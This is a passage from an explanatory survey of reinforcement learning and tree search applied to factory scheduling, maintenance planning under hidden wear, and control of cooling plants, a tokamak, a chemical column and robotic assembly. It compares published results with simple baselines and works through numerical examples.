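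The simulated factory was much simpler than a real one. It had up to 70 parts, while real factories handle hundreds, and it left out set-up times, transport and the availability of workers and machines. Rinciog and colleagues also compared the program only with the due-date rule and with tree search that used the same tiny number of simulations. They planned tests against exact solvers and genetic algorithms, which improve schedules by repeatedly combining and altering them.

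A 2023 thesis from the Technical University of Dortmund, *Demystifying reinforcement learning approaches for production scheduling*, made a more demanding comparison on two scheduling problems with random events. AlphaGo Zero narrowly beat priority rules and a model-free method called DDQN, but it did not beat any of the three stronger competitors. One used *constraint programming*, in which a solver rules out combinations that violate the problem's conditions and searches the rest. The other two, Monte Carlo tree search and a new method called Simulation Search, try out decisions in a simulator.

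The thesis and the experiment with 2,160 versions both suggest that when a simulator can finish a schedule quickly, looking ahead with it is valuable, but the trained network often adds little. A factory considering an AlphaZero-style scheduler should therefore compare it with a good constraint solver and with plain simulation under the same time limit. If the scheduler beats only a due-date rule, the factory may not need to train a network.

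### What 129 applications can show

Comparisons in most published applications are less careful. The review by Kemmerling and colleagues covers 129 articles on topics including drug design, circuit layout, power grids, mobile networks and driving. Six are on production. The review shows that the method is widely applicable and does not need DeepMind's resources. One team used up to 300 graphics processors, but many used only one, and a few trained their programs on laptops.

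Most researchers in the review chose problems that already resemble board games, with a finite list of actions, a definite end, predictable outcomes and a ready-made model. Kemmerling and colleagues could confirm genuine self-play in only one article, and the algorithm clearly competed against past results in only a handful.

The articles cannot show how often the method works. If 200 teams tried a method that was exactly as good as its rivals, about 100 would come out ahead by luck. If only those teams published, a reviewer would find 100 successes and no failures. The articles also rarely compare designs under the same conditions, so a good result may be due to the search, the network or some feature of the problem.

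The review also did not record whether anyone put the programs to use. The job-shop experiments of Kemmerling and Pirnay, the sheet-metal study and the Dortmund thesis all relied on test problems or simulations, so none measured what happens when a program schedules a working factory.

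## Maintenance: rare failures and hidden wear

A bad factory schedule shows up within days, when jobs finish late, but bad maintenance may not show up for decades. A railway that postpones renewing a stretch of track saves money at once and may run trains over it for years before the decision costs anything. Nobody can see exactly how worn the ground beneath the track is, and serious failures are rare. According to *An investigation of belief-free DRL and MCTS for inspection and maintenance planning* (Koutas, Bismut and Straub, 2023), operators of roads, bridges and pipelines mostly follow simple rules, such as fixed inspection intervals, combined with expert judgement.

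### Acting on a belief

A chess player can see every piece, but a maintenance engineer has to look for cracks inside a weld with an instrument that sometimes misses them. This is *partial observability*, meaning that the decision-maker sees only noisy or incomplete signs of the true state. Researchers call such a problem a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP).

The same reading can indicate different conditions in a new part and an old one, so maintenance decisions should use the part's history as well as its latest measurement. Because that history gets longer every year, it is usually summarised as a *belief state*, the probability of each possible true state given everything observed and done so far. If the model behind it is right, the belief state contains everything in the history that matters for the decision, so it can serve as the state of an ordinary Markov decision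 process.

Bhustali, Morato and colleagues (2026), in *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning*, give numbers that can illustrate an update. A component is undamaged, damaged or failed. In one time step, an undamaged component becomes damaged with a probability of 18%, and a damaged one fails with a probability of 13%. An inspection reports "damaged" for 80% of damaged components, but also for 20% of undamaged ones and 5% of failed ones. Suppose the operator starts out 60% sure that the component is undamaged, waits one step, inspects it and gets the report "damaged":

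| | Undamaged | Damaged | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief at the start | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| After one step of wear | 49.2% | 45.6% | 5.2% |
| Chance of this report in each state | 20% | 80% | 5% |
| Product of the two rows above | 9.8% | 36.5% | 0.3% |
| New belief | 21.1% | 78.3% | 0.6% |

The last row comes from dividing each product by their total, 46.6%. This calculation is Bayes' rule. If the report had been "undamaged", the chance of damage would still be 10%.

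Inspections have no counterpart in chess. They cost money and leave the component as it was, so they pay off only when the operator is unsure enough about its condition for the result to improve a later decision. Suppose a repair costs 50, leaving a damaged component alone costs 120 on average, and a perfect inspection costs 5. If the chance of damage is 50%, repairing without looking costs 50, doing nothing costs 60, and inspecting first costs 5 + 0.5 × 50 = 30. If the chance is 5%, doing nothing costs 6 and inspecting first costs 7.50.

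A planner therefore has to account for the information each action might reveal. Its search tree needs a branch for every possible inspection result, much like the branches for chance events in Stochastic MuZero. *SkyNet* (2026) notes that the original MuZero does not address partial observability.

### Too few failures to learn from

If a type of machine fails on average once in 1,000 machine-years, estimating its failure rate to within about 10% takes about 100 failures, or 100,000 machine-years of operation. A company with 500 machines would need 200 years to collect that much data. So many failures are needed because the number in a given period typically differs from its average by about the square root of that average. If the average is 100, the count will usually be between 90 and 110.

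Comparing two maintenance plans takes even longer. The company would need about 430,000 machine-years under each plan for a standard statistical test to have an 80% chance of detecting that a new plan raises the failure rate by 20%. Shorter trials can easily mislead. Even if the new plan doubled the failure rate, a trial of 1,000 machine-years would have a 14% chance of showing no failures.

Every game of chess gave AlphaZero a result to learn from, but nearly every machine gets through a year without failing, whether its maintenance was good or bad. A learner that skips a service therefore usually saves money and sees no failure. Old records don't solve this problem, because past maintenance affected which failures occurred. *Multi-Stage Stochastic Optimization and Reinforcement Learning Approaches for Dynamic Inspection* (2026) notes that future failures depend on the history of inspections.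 The records of a well-maintained fleet therefore contain little evidence about neglect, which is a general difficulty in learning from logged data.

A simulator can produce 100,000 machine-years with little computation, but its failure rate comes from the same scarce data. Chance also makes it hard to evaluate a policy in a simulator. In *IMP-MARL*, Leroy, Morato and colleagues (2023) needed 10,000 simulated episodes of 20 or 30 time steps to measure one policy's average result.

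To make learning easier, both they and Bhustali's team penalise the policy at each step by the probability of a failure times its cost, whether or not anything fails. If a failure would cost a million and has a 0.1% chance of happening this year, this year's penalty is 1,000. The average cost is the same as with real failures, but the learner gets feedback at every step. The method requires a model that can supply the probability.

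### One component with a known best plan

Koutas and colleagues tested a neural network and tree search on a problem small enough to solve exactly. A single component deteriorates over about 20 years. Its deterioration grows by roughly 6.4 units a year, though the rate varies from one component to another, and the component fails when the total passes a critical level. Every year the operator gets a noisy measurement of the deterioration, but not of its rate, and chooses one of four actions:

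| Action | Cost | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | None |
| Slow the wear | 1 | Every later year adds 0.2 units less |
| Partial repair | 5 | Removes 10.5 units at once |
| Replace | 100 | Starts again with a new component |

A failed component costs 150 a year until the operator repairs or replaces it.

The best action depends on how much time is left. With 20 years to go, slowing the wear prevents 20 × 0.2 = 4 units of deterioration for a cost of 1, while a partial repair removes 2.1 units for the same cost. With five years to go, slowing the wear prevents one unit. The two actions are about equally good when ten years remain. Accordingly, the exact solution mostly slows the wear in the first half of the component's life and repairs it in the second.

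An exact solution is possible because all the uncertainties follow bell curves and add up. Two estimates then describe the belief, one of the deterioration and one of its rate. Each new measurement moves the deterioration estimate towards the reading. In the first year, a measurement with a typical error of 0.5 moves it almost all the way, while one with a typical error of 50 moves it only about 15% of the way.

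Each year, the neural network received only the latest measurement and the previous action, not the belief. It was recurrent, meaning it carried a memory from one step to the next. The tree search started every decision from the exact belief and used the older UCT rule with random rollouts.

The network and tree search both did worse than the exact solution at every level of measurement error, but the network had the lower average cost. Tree search gave decent results for typical errors up to 50, but with larger errors it failed to adapt, and its costs rose well above the network's. Early in the component's life, it chose more or less at random between doing nothing and slowing the wear.

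Random rollouts are probably part of the reason. They worked well for job-shop scheduling, where even a random schedule is valid and has an informative length. Here, a rollout picks each of the four actions equally often, so it replaces the component every four years on average. The component therefore rarely fails, which makes neglect look harmless. The replacements also cause the total cost to vary by around 150 between rollouts. Slowing the wear costs 1, and estimating the average total cost to within 1 would take over 20,000 rollouts.

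The network also handled delayed effects poorly. Unless the measurements were very poor, it prevented failures with partial repairs alone and never used the cheap action whose benefit comes later. Separate training runs produced quite different strategies with similar costs.

The tree search had no trained network to supply priors and values, so this did not test AlphaZero's full method. A value network trained on sensibly maintained components could replace the rollouts. Koutas and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches but did not try it. The search also had an exact belief to work from, which a real operator often can't calculate, and the team expects it to do worse without one.

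### Swiss railway track

Koutas and colleagues advise giving the network the belief as an input wherever it can be computed. Arcieri, Hoelzl and colleagues (2023), in *POMDP inference and robust solution via deep reinforcement learning*, measured how much this helps, using data from the Swiss Federal Railways. A diagnostic vehicle measured the track twice a year between 2008 and 2018, and its readings yield a roughness figure that is correlated with damage in the ground below. The team used 62 series of these figures, together with the maintenance logs, to fit a model with four hidden conditions that describes how the track deteriorates and what repairs achieve.

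Every six months, the policy can do nothing, pack the ballast under the track (*tamping*) or replace the track and its foundation. The team ran each policy through 100,000 simulated periods of 25 years:

| Policy | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Best policy if the true condition were visible | 13,315 |
| Q_MDP, a dynamic-programming method | 14,374 |
| Network given the belief | 14,677 |
| Transformer network given all past measurements and actions | 17,196 |
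| Recurrent network given the last three measurements | 18,167 |

The networks that used raw measurements led to costs 17% and 24% higher than the network given the belief, even after far longer training. The recurrent network's worst run cost 404,150, more than three times as much as the worst run of the network given the belief.

Even with beliefs, though, the network's decisions cost 2% more than those of Q_MDP, which needs no neural network. Q_MDP calculates the value of each action as if the track's true condition will be visible from the next step on, and averages these values over the belief. Because of this assumption, it never pays for an inspection. That does no harm here, because the vehicle measures the track every six months anyway.

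The simulated tracks followed the same model that produced the beliefs, so the beliefs were more accurate than they would be on real track. When the team varied the model within the range the data allowed, the network's cost rose to 14,901, and training on varied models brought it down to 14,648. The team did not compare its policies with the railway's current practice or report that the railway used any of them.

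### Systems with many components

With three possible actions for each component, there are 81 combinations for four components and about 5 × 10⁴⁷ for 100. Researchers therefore often give each component its own decision-maker, or *agent*, which acts using only the belief about that component. This keeps the problem manageable but makes it harder for the agents to coordinate.

Bhustali and colleagues measured the loss this causes on invented systems of four components, which are small enough to solve almost optimally. They compared nine learning methods with an inspection rule that has three settings: how often to inspect, how many components to inspect each time, and how much damage triggers a repair. The rule starts with the components most likely to have failed. They tried every combination of settings and kept the best.

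| The system works as long as | Near-optimal cost | Tuned inspection rule | Best learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one component works | 50.4 | +39% | +1% |
| At least two work | 138.6 | +15% | +2% |
| At least three work | 303.9 | +18% | +2% |
| All four work | 747.5 | +22% | 0% |

Methods with separate agents did almost perfectly when all four components had to work, with an average excess cost of 0.3%, but the excess rose to 10.3% when one working component was enough. The cheapest plan in that case is to maintain two components and let the other two fail, and separate agents have trouble settling on which two.

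The best policy with separate agents repairs components 1 and 2 every five steps, at staggered times, and never inspects anything. This fixed calendar costs 53.6, against 70.2 for the tuned inspection rule. The inspection rule always attends to the components most likely to have failed, so it can't deliberately give up on two of them. A tuned calendar would have been a stronger baseline, so the 39% in the table overstates how much a learned policy gains over simple rules.

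Leroy and colleagues studied larger systems, with up to 100 agents, in which cracks grow in the components according to engineering models. One set of systems represents offshore wind farms, where each turbine also has a part below the seabed that nobody can inspect or repair. Learned policies beat a tuned inspection rule in most settings, but the results varied between training runs and some policies did worse than the rule. The learned policies had a smaller advantage in systems with fewer than 50 agents when every maintenance campaign had a fixed cost, because the rule automatically groups inspections. Neither this study nor Bhustali's used records from real equipment or reported a deployment.

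Borsotti, Jiang and Negenborn (2026), in *Review of deep reinforcement learning for offshore wind farm maintenance planning*, see "clear potential" in deep reinforcement learning for these wind farms, where harsh weather and long distances complicate repairs. For aircraft, *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning in Aviation Applications* (2022) describes a look-ahead method for scheduling maintenance checks, which its developers tested on data from an Airbus A320-family fleet. It also describes a learned policy that beat three common maintenance strategies, but only in simulation.

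### Six bearings and a misleading score

*Planning or Learning* (Lee, Venkatraman and Farahat, 2026), a comparison from Hitachi's laboratory in California, shows how much such results depend on the scoring rule. It uses real recordings of six bearings that ran until they failed, after 1.4 to 7.8 hours. In the simulation, the bearings run side by side for 8,000 steps, and a single crew can service one bearing per step. The score deducts 1 for each step that a bearing runs, 25 for each service and a penalty for each failure. Once a bearing has failed, nothing more is deducted for it.

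| | Cost at a penalty of 5,000 | Failures | Cost at a penalty of 10,000 | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner looking 20 steps ahead | 49,176 | 0 | 49,176 | 0 |
| Threshold rule | 231,336 | 0 | 231,336 | 0 |
| DQN (model-free) | 37,534 | 6 | 66,856 | 5.7 |
| PPO (model-free) | 47,427 | 2.6 | 54,780 | 1.2 |

At a penalty of 5,000, DQN let every bearing fail, which was the plan with the lowest possible cost. Letting even the most durable bearing fail costs 7,803 (2,803 for its running time plus the penalty), while keeping it running to the end costs at least 8,000. The score does not include the value of the work a running bearing does, so it favours putting off repairs.

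A penalty of 10,000 for failure makes it worthwhile to keep the bearings running, but DQN still did almost no maintenance. Lee and colleagues suspect that discounting is the cause, because with γ = 0.99 a penalty 500 steps away counts for less than 1% of its size. But discounting can't be the whole explanation, because the crew can wait to service a bearing until just before it would fail, when discounting hardly reduces the penalty. The team also lists other possible causes, including too little exploration.

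Multiplying the penalty by ten during training did not reliably reduce failures. Forcing the program to service something whenever a bearing had less than a quarter of its life left worked better, but usually cost much more.

The planner's perfect record does not show that planning is better than learning. Lee and colleagues had constrained it to allow no bearing failures, and all the programs received each bearing's true remaining life, which removes the main difficulty of real maintenance. The threshold rule's poor result is not very informative either, because nobody had tuned the rule. Judging by its cost, it serviced bearings about 7,600 times in 8,000 steps, compared with 49 for the planner. The team does not report using any of these policies on working machines.

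### Why a tuned threshold is hard to beat

A typical threshold rule is to inspect a part every year and replace it once a crack exceeds a certain length. For a single part, a rule like this can be the best possible policy. If a replacement costs 50 and lasts about ten years, postponing it by a year saves about 5. If a failure costs an extra 500, postponing is worthwhile as long as the chance of a failure in the coming year is below 1%. Wear only increases that chance, so the best policy is to replace the part once it reaches a certain level of wear, and a neural network could at best learn the same level.

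Hidden wear complicates this only slightly, because the operator can apply the threshold to the believed probability of damage.

Thresholds are also easy to tune. The inspection rule in Bhustali's study has at most 240 combinations of settings, so the team could simulate each one 100,000 times and be fairly sure of finding the best. The neural network that Koutas and colleagues trained has 57,195 parameters, and different training runs produced different strategies. An engineer can also compare a threshold with experience and explain it to a regulator, which is much harder to do with a neural network. *COOL-MC* (2026) addresses this with tools to verify and explain learned policies for maintaining a network of bridges.

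A threshold can work as well as more elaborate calculations. *Risk or Replace* (2026) tested a threshold that adapts as data come in against a more complex Bayesian policy. On real data, the threshold policy cost 0.63% less on average and was much faster to compute. The Bayesian policy did slightly better only with the smallest training sets.

Fixed thresholds work less well when components affect each other. For example, a worn part in an offshore wind turbine may not justify a boat trip of its own, but it may well be worth replacing if the boat is already going to the wind farm. The right threshold for each turbine then depends on the state of all the others, which makes look-ahead or learning more useful.

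A planner can also build on a simple rule instead of replacing it. *Dynamic Repair and Maintenance of Heterogeneous Machines Dispersed on a Network* (Tian and Shone, 2026) considers one repairer who travels between machines at different locations. Tian and Shone start with a rule that ranks the machines by an index, and prove that it is optimal in certain special cases. Their program then looks for better actions using rollouts that follow this rule instead of choosing actions at random. When the rollouts don't identify the best action with enough confidence, the program follows the rule.

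## From the simulator to a real machine

The learned maintenance policies in the previous section were trained in simulators because real equipment produces experience very slowly. AlphaZero trained on about 2.9 billion sampled positions for each game. A plant that makes one decision every five minutes would take about 27,000 years to produce that many.

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a program that learned to run the cooling at two large sites. It had a few weeks to match the existing controller. It collected around 10,000 samples a month, which is the number of positions AlphaZero used in two and a half of its 700,000 training steps.

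A narrow task can require far less practice than chess. *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ibarz, Tan and colleagues, 2020) reports that robots using model-free methods learned to open a door or stack Lego blocks in two to four hours of real practice. In one block-stacking experiment, a method that learned a model took about ten minutes. But each robot learned only one skill, in a laboratory where mistakes such as dropping a block do no harm.

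### Nine obstacles

Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester (2019), in *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, list nine challenges that hold reinforcement learning back outside simulations. The cooling trial ran into all of them:

| Challenge | Example from the cooling trial |
|---|---|
| Learning from fixed records of another controller | The old controller had hardly varied its settings, so the records showed little about alternatives |
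| Few samples from the real system | About 300 a day |
| Many measurements and continuous settings | 50 measurements and 12 settings |
| Safety limits | 59 limits on the settings and 24 on the measurements |
| Hidden or changing conditions | Dirt builds up in heat exchangers, and temperature sensors drift |
| Unclear or conflicting goals | The team found it very hard to put a price on exceeding a limit |
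| Operators who want explanations | The program predicted energy use over a fixed period, which managers understand more easily than discounting |
| Decisions in real time | One minute to choose the settings |
| Delays | Some settings take effect within five minutes, others over weeks |

AlphaZero had to deal with only two of these difficulties in board games: a clock, and a reward that arrives at the end.

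In *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*, Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020) measured the effect of eight of the nine challenges, leaving out explanations. They trained two model-free programs, D4PG and DMPO, to balance a pole on a cart and to make three simulated bodies walk, and then made the tasks more realistic.

One way to measure the harm from learning on a live system is to add up the reward a program loses through poor decisions before it reaches its final level. By this measure, DMPO lost almost ten times as much as D4PG. In a simulator, poor decisions only waste computing time, but in a plant they could mean months of wasted energy or spoiled product.

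Late measurements and late actions quickly lowered the scores. Late rewards did little harm until the delay reached about 100 steps, except on the difficult humanoid task. To see why late measurements are so damaging, suppose a machine is 1 unit away from its correct setting, and the controller always removes the whole deviation it measures. With up-to-date measurements, the deviation disappears after one step. If the measurements arrive one step late, the deviation cycles through 1, 1, 0, −1, −1, 0 forever, because the controller keeps correcting errors it has already corrected. If they arrive two steps late, the swings grow, and the deviation reaches 4 by the tenth step. A controller can avoid this if its state includes its own recent actions, because it can then allow for corrections that have yet to show up in the measurements.

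Some difficulties were mild. Adding irrelevant measurements slowed learning slightly, but the programs still reached their best scores on every task except the humanoid. A sensor that occasionally got stuck at its last value did less harm than one that dropped out and sent a default value.

The damage was much greater when the team combined the difficulties. In the mild version, actions and measurements were each three steps late, rewards were ten steps late, and there was a 1% chance of a sensor getting stuck or dropping out. D4PG came close to its best score with any one of these difficulties, but not with all of them together:

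| D4PG's score (maximum 1,000) | No difficulties | Mild | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | 860 | 482 | 175 | 108 |
| Two-legged walker | 983 | 514 | 75 | 60 |
| Four-legged walker | 999 | 788 | 268 | 281 |
| Humanoid | 934 | 103 | 1 | 1 |

Sampled MuZero later did much better on these tasks at the mild level, so a better algorithm can make up for much of the difficulty. At the hard level, however, its scores collapsed too.

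### Practising with varied physics

A simulator removes the shortage of samples, but it introduces a *simulator gap*, the difference between the simulator's behaviour and the real system's. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues took policies that D4PG had learned under standard physics and changed one physical quantity, such as friction or pole length. Many of the policies then failed completely.

Suppose each unit of correction moves a simulated machine by one unit. A program trained in that simulator learns to correct the whole deviation at once. If the real machine responds twice as strongly, the first correction overshoots the target by the size of the original deviation, and the next overshoots by the same amount in the other direction.

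The usual remedy is *domain randomisation*. Engineers choose the physical quantities they are unsure about and a plausible range for each. The simulator draws new values from these ranges before every practice run, and the program has to find a policy that does well on average. In the example, suppose the machine's response to a unit of correction is equally likely to be 0.5, 1 or 2. The best fixed policy, if the aim is to minimise the average squared deviation after one step, is to correct two thirds of the measured deviation:

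| True response to one unit of correction | Deviation left after correcting all of it | Deviation left after correcting two thirds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 67% |
| 1 | 0% | 33% |
| 2 | −100% | −33% |
| 4 (outside the training range) | −300% | −167% |

The randomised policy always reduces the deviation within the range, but as a trade-off it no longer fully corrects the standard machine in a single step. Outside the range, every correction increases the deviation.

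A program with a memory can avoid much of this compromise. It can measure how strongly the machine responded to its first correction, then remove the rest of the deviation in the second step. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues call this approach *system identification*. They also found that wider ranges slowed learning on all four tasks, so randomising everything heavily is not a good solution.

Randomisation also can't help with effects that the simulator leaves out. If the simulator has no valve friction, no choice of ranges will prepare a policy for a valve that sticks. Some systems are hard to simulate at all. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues point out that data-centre cooling plants are too complex to model properly, and that for robot arms that assemble arbitrary objects, modelling every object would be impractical.

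### Fitting a simulator to the plant

Engineers can narrow the gap with measurements. They feed the simulator the settings that the plant actually used, compare its predictions with the recorded temperatures and flows, and adjust the unknown quantities until the two agree. They then test the adjusted simulator on records they had set aside. A simulator kept matched to a particular machine in this way is often called a *digital twin*.

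Records from normal operation may not be enough to show whether a simulator is right. Suppose a valve has always been 40% open and the vessel it heats has always been at 80 °C. In one simulator, the vessel is at 40 °C with the valve closed, and each percentage point of opening adds 1 °C. In another, it is at 0 °C with the valve closed, and each point adds 2 °C. Both match every record, but with the valve 60% open, the first predicts 100 °C and the second 120 °C. To find out which is right, someone has to move the valve on the real plant.

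The simulator's fit also goes out of date. Luo and colleagues observed that a chiller gradually loses efficiency as its heat exchanger gets dirty, and that cleaning restores the efficiency immediately. A simulator fitted to records from the month before a cleaning would be wrong afterwards.

### Learning from records alone

In *offline* reinforcement learning, a program learns from records without a simulator. It first estimates the value of each action in each state, then looks for a policy that chooses actions with high values.

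The records cover only what the old controller did, so the program may greatly overestimate an action that isn't in them. Choosing the action with the highest estimate favours such errors, as it does when a planner searches a faulty model. Unlike MuZero, an offline program can't discover these errors through practice. When Dulac-Arnold and colleagues trained D4PG only on records, it failed to learn any of the four tasks. CRR, a method that imitates the recorded actions that seem better than average, performed decently on the two-legged and four-legged walkers but failed on the other two tasks. Using five times as many records made little difference.

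Many offline methods penalise actions that differ from the recorded ones. One common form chooses the action a that maximises

λ Q(s,a) − (a − b)²

Here Q is the estimated value, b is the action in the records, and λ is the weight given to the estimate. Suppose the old controller ran a fan at 80% in some situation, and the program estimates that each percentage point reduction in speed adds 1 to the value. With λ = 10, the best choice is 75%. With λ = 40 it is 60%, which may be far outside anything in the records. Raising λ therefore moves the program away from the old controller's choices and towards relying on estimates that no data support.

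The cooling trial ran into a related problem. Because the old controller had hardly varied its settings, the neural network learned to ignore them and predicted energy use from the other measurements. Its predictions were accurate but useless for choosing settings. Luo and colleagues discovered this by testing the network on questions engineers could already answer, such as how energy use changes when the chilled-water target rises by half a degree Fahrenheit. Part of their solution was to favour data collected while their own program was in control, which covered a wider range of settings.

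### The controllers that plants already have

A learned controller has to compete with the one it would replace. In many plants, that is a *PID controller*, which adjusts one setting based on one measurement. Its output is a weighted sum of the present error (proportional), the accumulated error (integral) and the error's rate of change (derivative). PID controllers are simple and need no model of the plant, but each controls only its own valve or fan and does not plan ahead.

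*Model predictive control*, which Bertsekas likened to AlphaZero, plans ahead. Suppose a server room is at 24 °C and must not exceed 25 °C. The cooling can lower the temperature by at most 1 °C per step. The servers are forecast to add no heat in the next step, then enough to raise the temperature by 2 °C in each of the following two. If cooling starts only when the heat arrives, the room reaches 25 °C and then 26 °C. A PID controller would start even later, because it reacts to errors it has measured. A model predictive controller calculates all three steps, so it starts cooling now and plans for 23, 24 and 25 °C, revising the plan after each step.

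The model usually consists of equations that engineers have written for the plant. Luo and colleagues preferred reinforcement learning because otherwise someone would have to develop, validate and maintain a detailed physical model for every building.

Reinforcement learning can also reduce computation during operation. *Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Control of a District Cooling Energy Plant* (2022) reports that a learned controller cut energy costs by 8% against a baseline, with a fraction of the real-time computation that model predictive control needs. Published savings from model predictive control are similar, but they come from other studies, so the comparison is indirect.

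### Cooling buildings

Luo's trial used a program called BCOOLER, which sets targets for a plant's existing controllers. DeepMind and Google tested it with Trane Technologies, which makes building management systems, at a university campus and at a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic.

Every five minutes, BCOOLER generates about 100,000 combinations of settings. A group of neural networks predicts each combination's energy use and whether any temperature or flow would exceed its limits. The program discards the combinations that seem likely to break a limit, and usually picks the one with the lowest predicted energy use. It counts disagreement among the networks against a combination, since disagreement suggests that the prediction is unreliable. Occasionally it favours a combination on which they disagree, to learn something new. It retrains the networks every day on all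 the data so far.

BCOOLER used reinforcement learning, but without tree search or self-play. It could not search a tree because it had no model that could generate the states to search through. The time limit was not the reason, since AlphaZero can run its usual 800 simulations many times over in a minute.

BCOOLER and Trane's rule-based controller ran on alternate days for three months. The team excluded the first two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling demand. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), BCOOLER used 9% less energy than Trane's controller at the campus and 13% less at the mixed-use complex, and it stayed within the comfort limits about as often.

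BCOOLER saved some energy by sometimes running the cooling towers harder, which let the chillers work more efficiently and reduced total energy use. The baseline was reasonably strong because engineers had tuned its rules before the trial. Savings were smaller in hot weather and at high demand, when the machines were running near full capacity and the program had fewer choices. Both tests took place as the seasons changed, so savings over a whole year could be different. The team could not test which parts of the program mattered because each comparison would have taken too long.

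### Cooling data centres

Google's data centres are the most famous example of this kind of control, but the public evidence for them is weaker. In 2016, Google reported that recommendations from neural networks had cut the energy used for cooling by 40%. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that other researchers later criticised this claim for its lack of peer review and reproducibility. The survey for economists does not count the system as confirmed reinforcement learning, because it might be predictive control. The classification partly depends on how the terms are defined. Luo and colleagues, some of whom work at Google, describe BCOOLER's core algorithm as similar to the one in Google's data centres, and a program that predicts the results of each option and picks the best shares features with both reinforcement learning and predictive control.

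*Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent trial in more detail. The controller learned entirely from the records of a commercial data centre in China. It sets the fan speed and cold-water valve of up to 11 cooling units at once, whereas the existing PID controllers each handled one unit.

The program penalises departures from the recorded actions, as in the formula above, and adds a check based on physics. One part of its model predicts how the room will change over the next few minutes. Another starts from the predicted state and predicts the change in reverse. If the two changes don't cancel out, the prediction is probably unreliable, so training steers the policy away from that action. This lets the policy depart further from the old controller's actions where the model appears reliable.

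The data centre's operator at first let the team control only four cooling units in a room, then six, and finally all of them. In more than 2,000 hours of operation during 2024, the team observed no breach of the temperature limits. The energy used by the cooling units, as a share of what the servers used, fell by 14–21%. Most of the saving probably came from slower fans. A fan's power use rises with the cube of its speed, so a fan running 10% slower uses about 27% less power.

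The cooling units had used only 4–6% as much electricity as the servers, so the saving amounts to roughly 1% of the servers' consumption. The reported savings also leave out the chillers that supply the cold water, and the learned policy tended to open the water valves slightly further. The largest savings, 20% and 21%, come from comparing runs in October and November with PID control on two days in May. Alternating days, as in Luo's trial, would have been fairer.

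Zhan and colleagues also built a small test room with 22 servers to compare methods that the data centre's operator would not have allowed there. Two other learning methods used little energy but let the air get too warm. The team's own method stayed within the temperature limit at every load, and they report that it was more efficient than both PID and model predictive control. Each method ran for only six hours at each load.

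Learned controllers do not always beat simple rules. In *LC-Opt* (2025), a simulated benchmark for liquid cooling, a learned controller that could not adjust individual valves kept the temperature in the ideal range less often than a standard set of rules. Cooling improved when the learned controller could adjust the valves, because it could then direct cooling to the busiest servers. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) concludes that evidence from deployments has lagged behind the sophistication of the algorithms.

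### Shaping a fusion plasma

Fusion researchers had a good simulator. A tokamak uses magnetic fields to keep extremely hot gas, called plasma, away from its walls. *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (Degrave, Felici and colleagues, 2022) describes a neural network that controlled the 19 magnetic coils of a tokamak in Lausanne, adjusting their voltages 10,000 times a second. AlphaZero's usual search takes about 40 milliseconds, long enough for 400 of these adjustments.

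Engineers normally combine several controllers for the plasma's position, current and shape, and have to redesign or retune them for a new shape. The team, from DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center, instead described the desired shape in the reward. They trained the network in a physics simulator with MPO, the model-free method that DMPO builds on. During training they varied properties of the plasma that they could not know in advance.

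The network then controlled the real tokamak without further training. It produced several plasma shapes and held two separate plasmas in the machine at once. This is strong evidence that a policy trained in simulation can work on a real machine, at least where the physics is well understood. The evidence that learning beats conventional control is weaker, because the experiments were demonstrations and not a systematic comparison.

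### A distillation column in Japan

The longest-running industrial example is at a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, where ENEOS Materials makes butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. In one distillation column, operators had to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible. PID control and more advanced methods had not solved the problem.

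ENEOS and the automation company Yokogawa used a reinforcement learning algorithm called FKDPP (Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming), which is not a version of AlphaZero. Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology developed it to learn from a limited number of trials, even with many sensors and valves (Yokogawa, 2022).

Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* gives the most detailed account of the project, based on a talk by Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS. The team built a simulator from plant data and trained the program there. Engineers then examined its decisions and sent it back for more training if they couldn't explain its behaviour or see a clear energy benefit. For the next six months, operators reviewed its recommendations and manually entered the ones they accepted. After that, the program got direct control,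 within fixed limits and with the plant's existing safety systems still active.

It first ran the column for 35 days in early 2022 without an operator having to take over. Yokogawa (2023) reports that it then ran for almost a year, through seasonal temperature changes of about 40 °C, and used 40% less steam than manual control. ENEOS officially adopted it in March 2023. By the time of Sakura's talk in 2026, it had been running for more than four years.

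The 40% applies to the steam previously used to keep the liquid level steady, not to the whole plant's consumption. The comparison is with human operators, so it does not show whether a newly designed model predictive controller could have done as well. Yokogawa sells the system and sponsored Control Global's coverage. Still, four years of routine production is better evidence of reliability than any simulation could provide.

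ENEOS chose this column because the usual methods had failed there. Sakura said the company did not want to replace PID or advanced control "where they already work well".

### Robotic assembly from success or failure

*AlphaNIST* (Zhang, Akinola and colleagues, 2026), whose name refers to AlphaZero and its predecessors, shows how far simulation had come by October 2026. It trained a simulated robot arm on a standard test board from NIST, the US standards agency. The board has 20 tasks, such as inserting pegs, meshing gears, plugging in connectors and screwing nuts onto bolts. Some parts are only 4 mm across and fit with almost no clearance.

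The robot receives a reward of 1 when a part is within a millimetre of its final position, minus a small penalty for forceful or rapid movements. It gets no reward for partial progress. The program uses no human demonstrations or tree search. It uses PPO, the model-free method that did poorly in the job-shop and bearing experiments.

A robot that starts with random movements would almost never screw on a nut, so it would have no successes to learn from. The team therefore prepared a large collection of starting situations, ranging from parts lying loose on the table to parts that are almost in place. If the robot has recently succeeded from a given start with probability p, the program picks that start with a probability proportional to

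√(p(1 − p)) + a small constant

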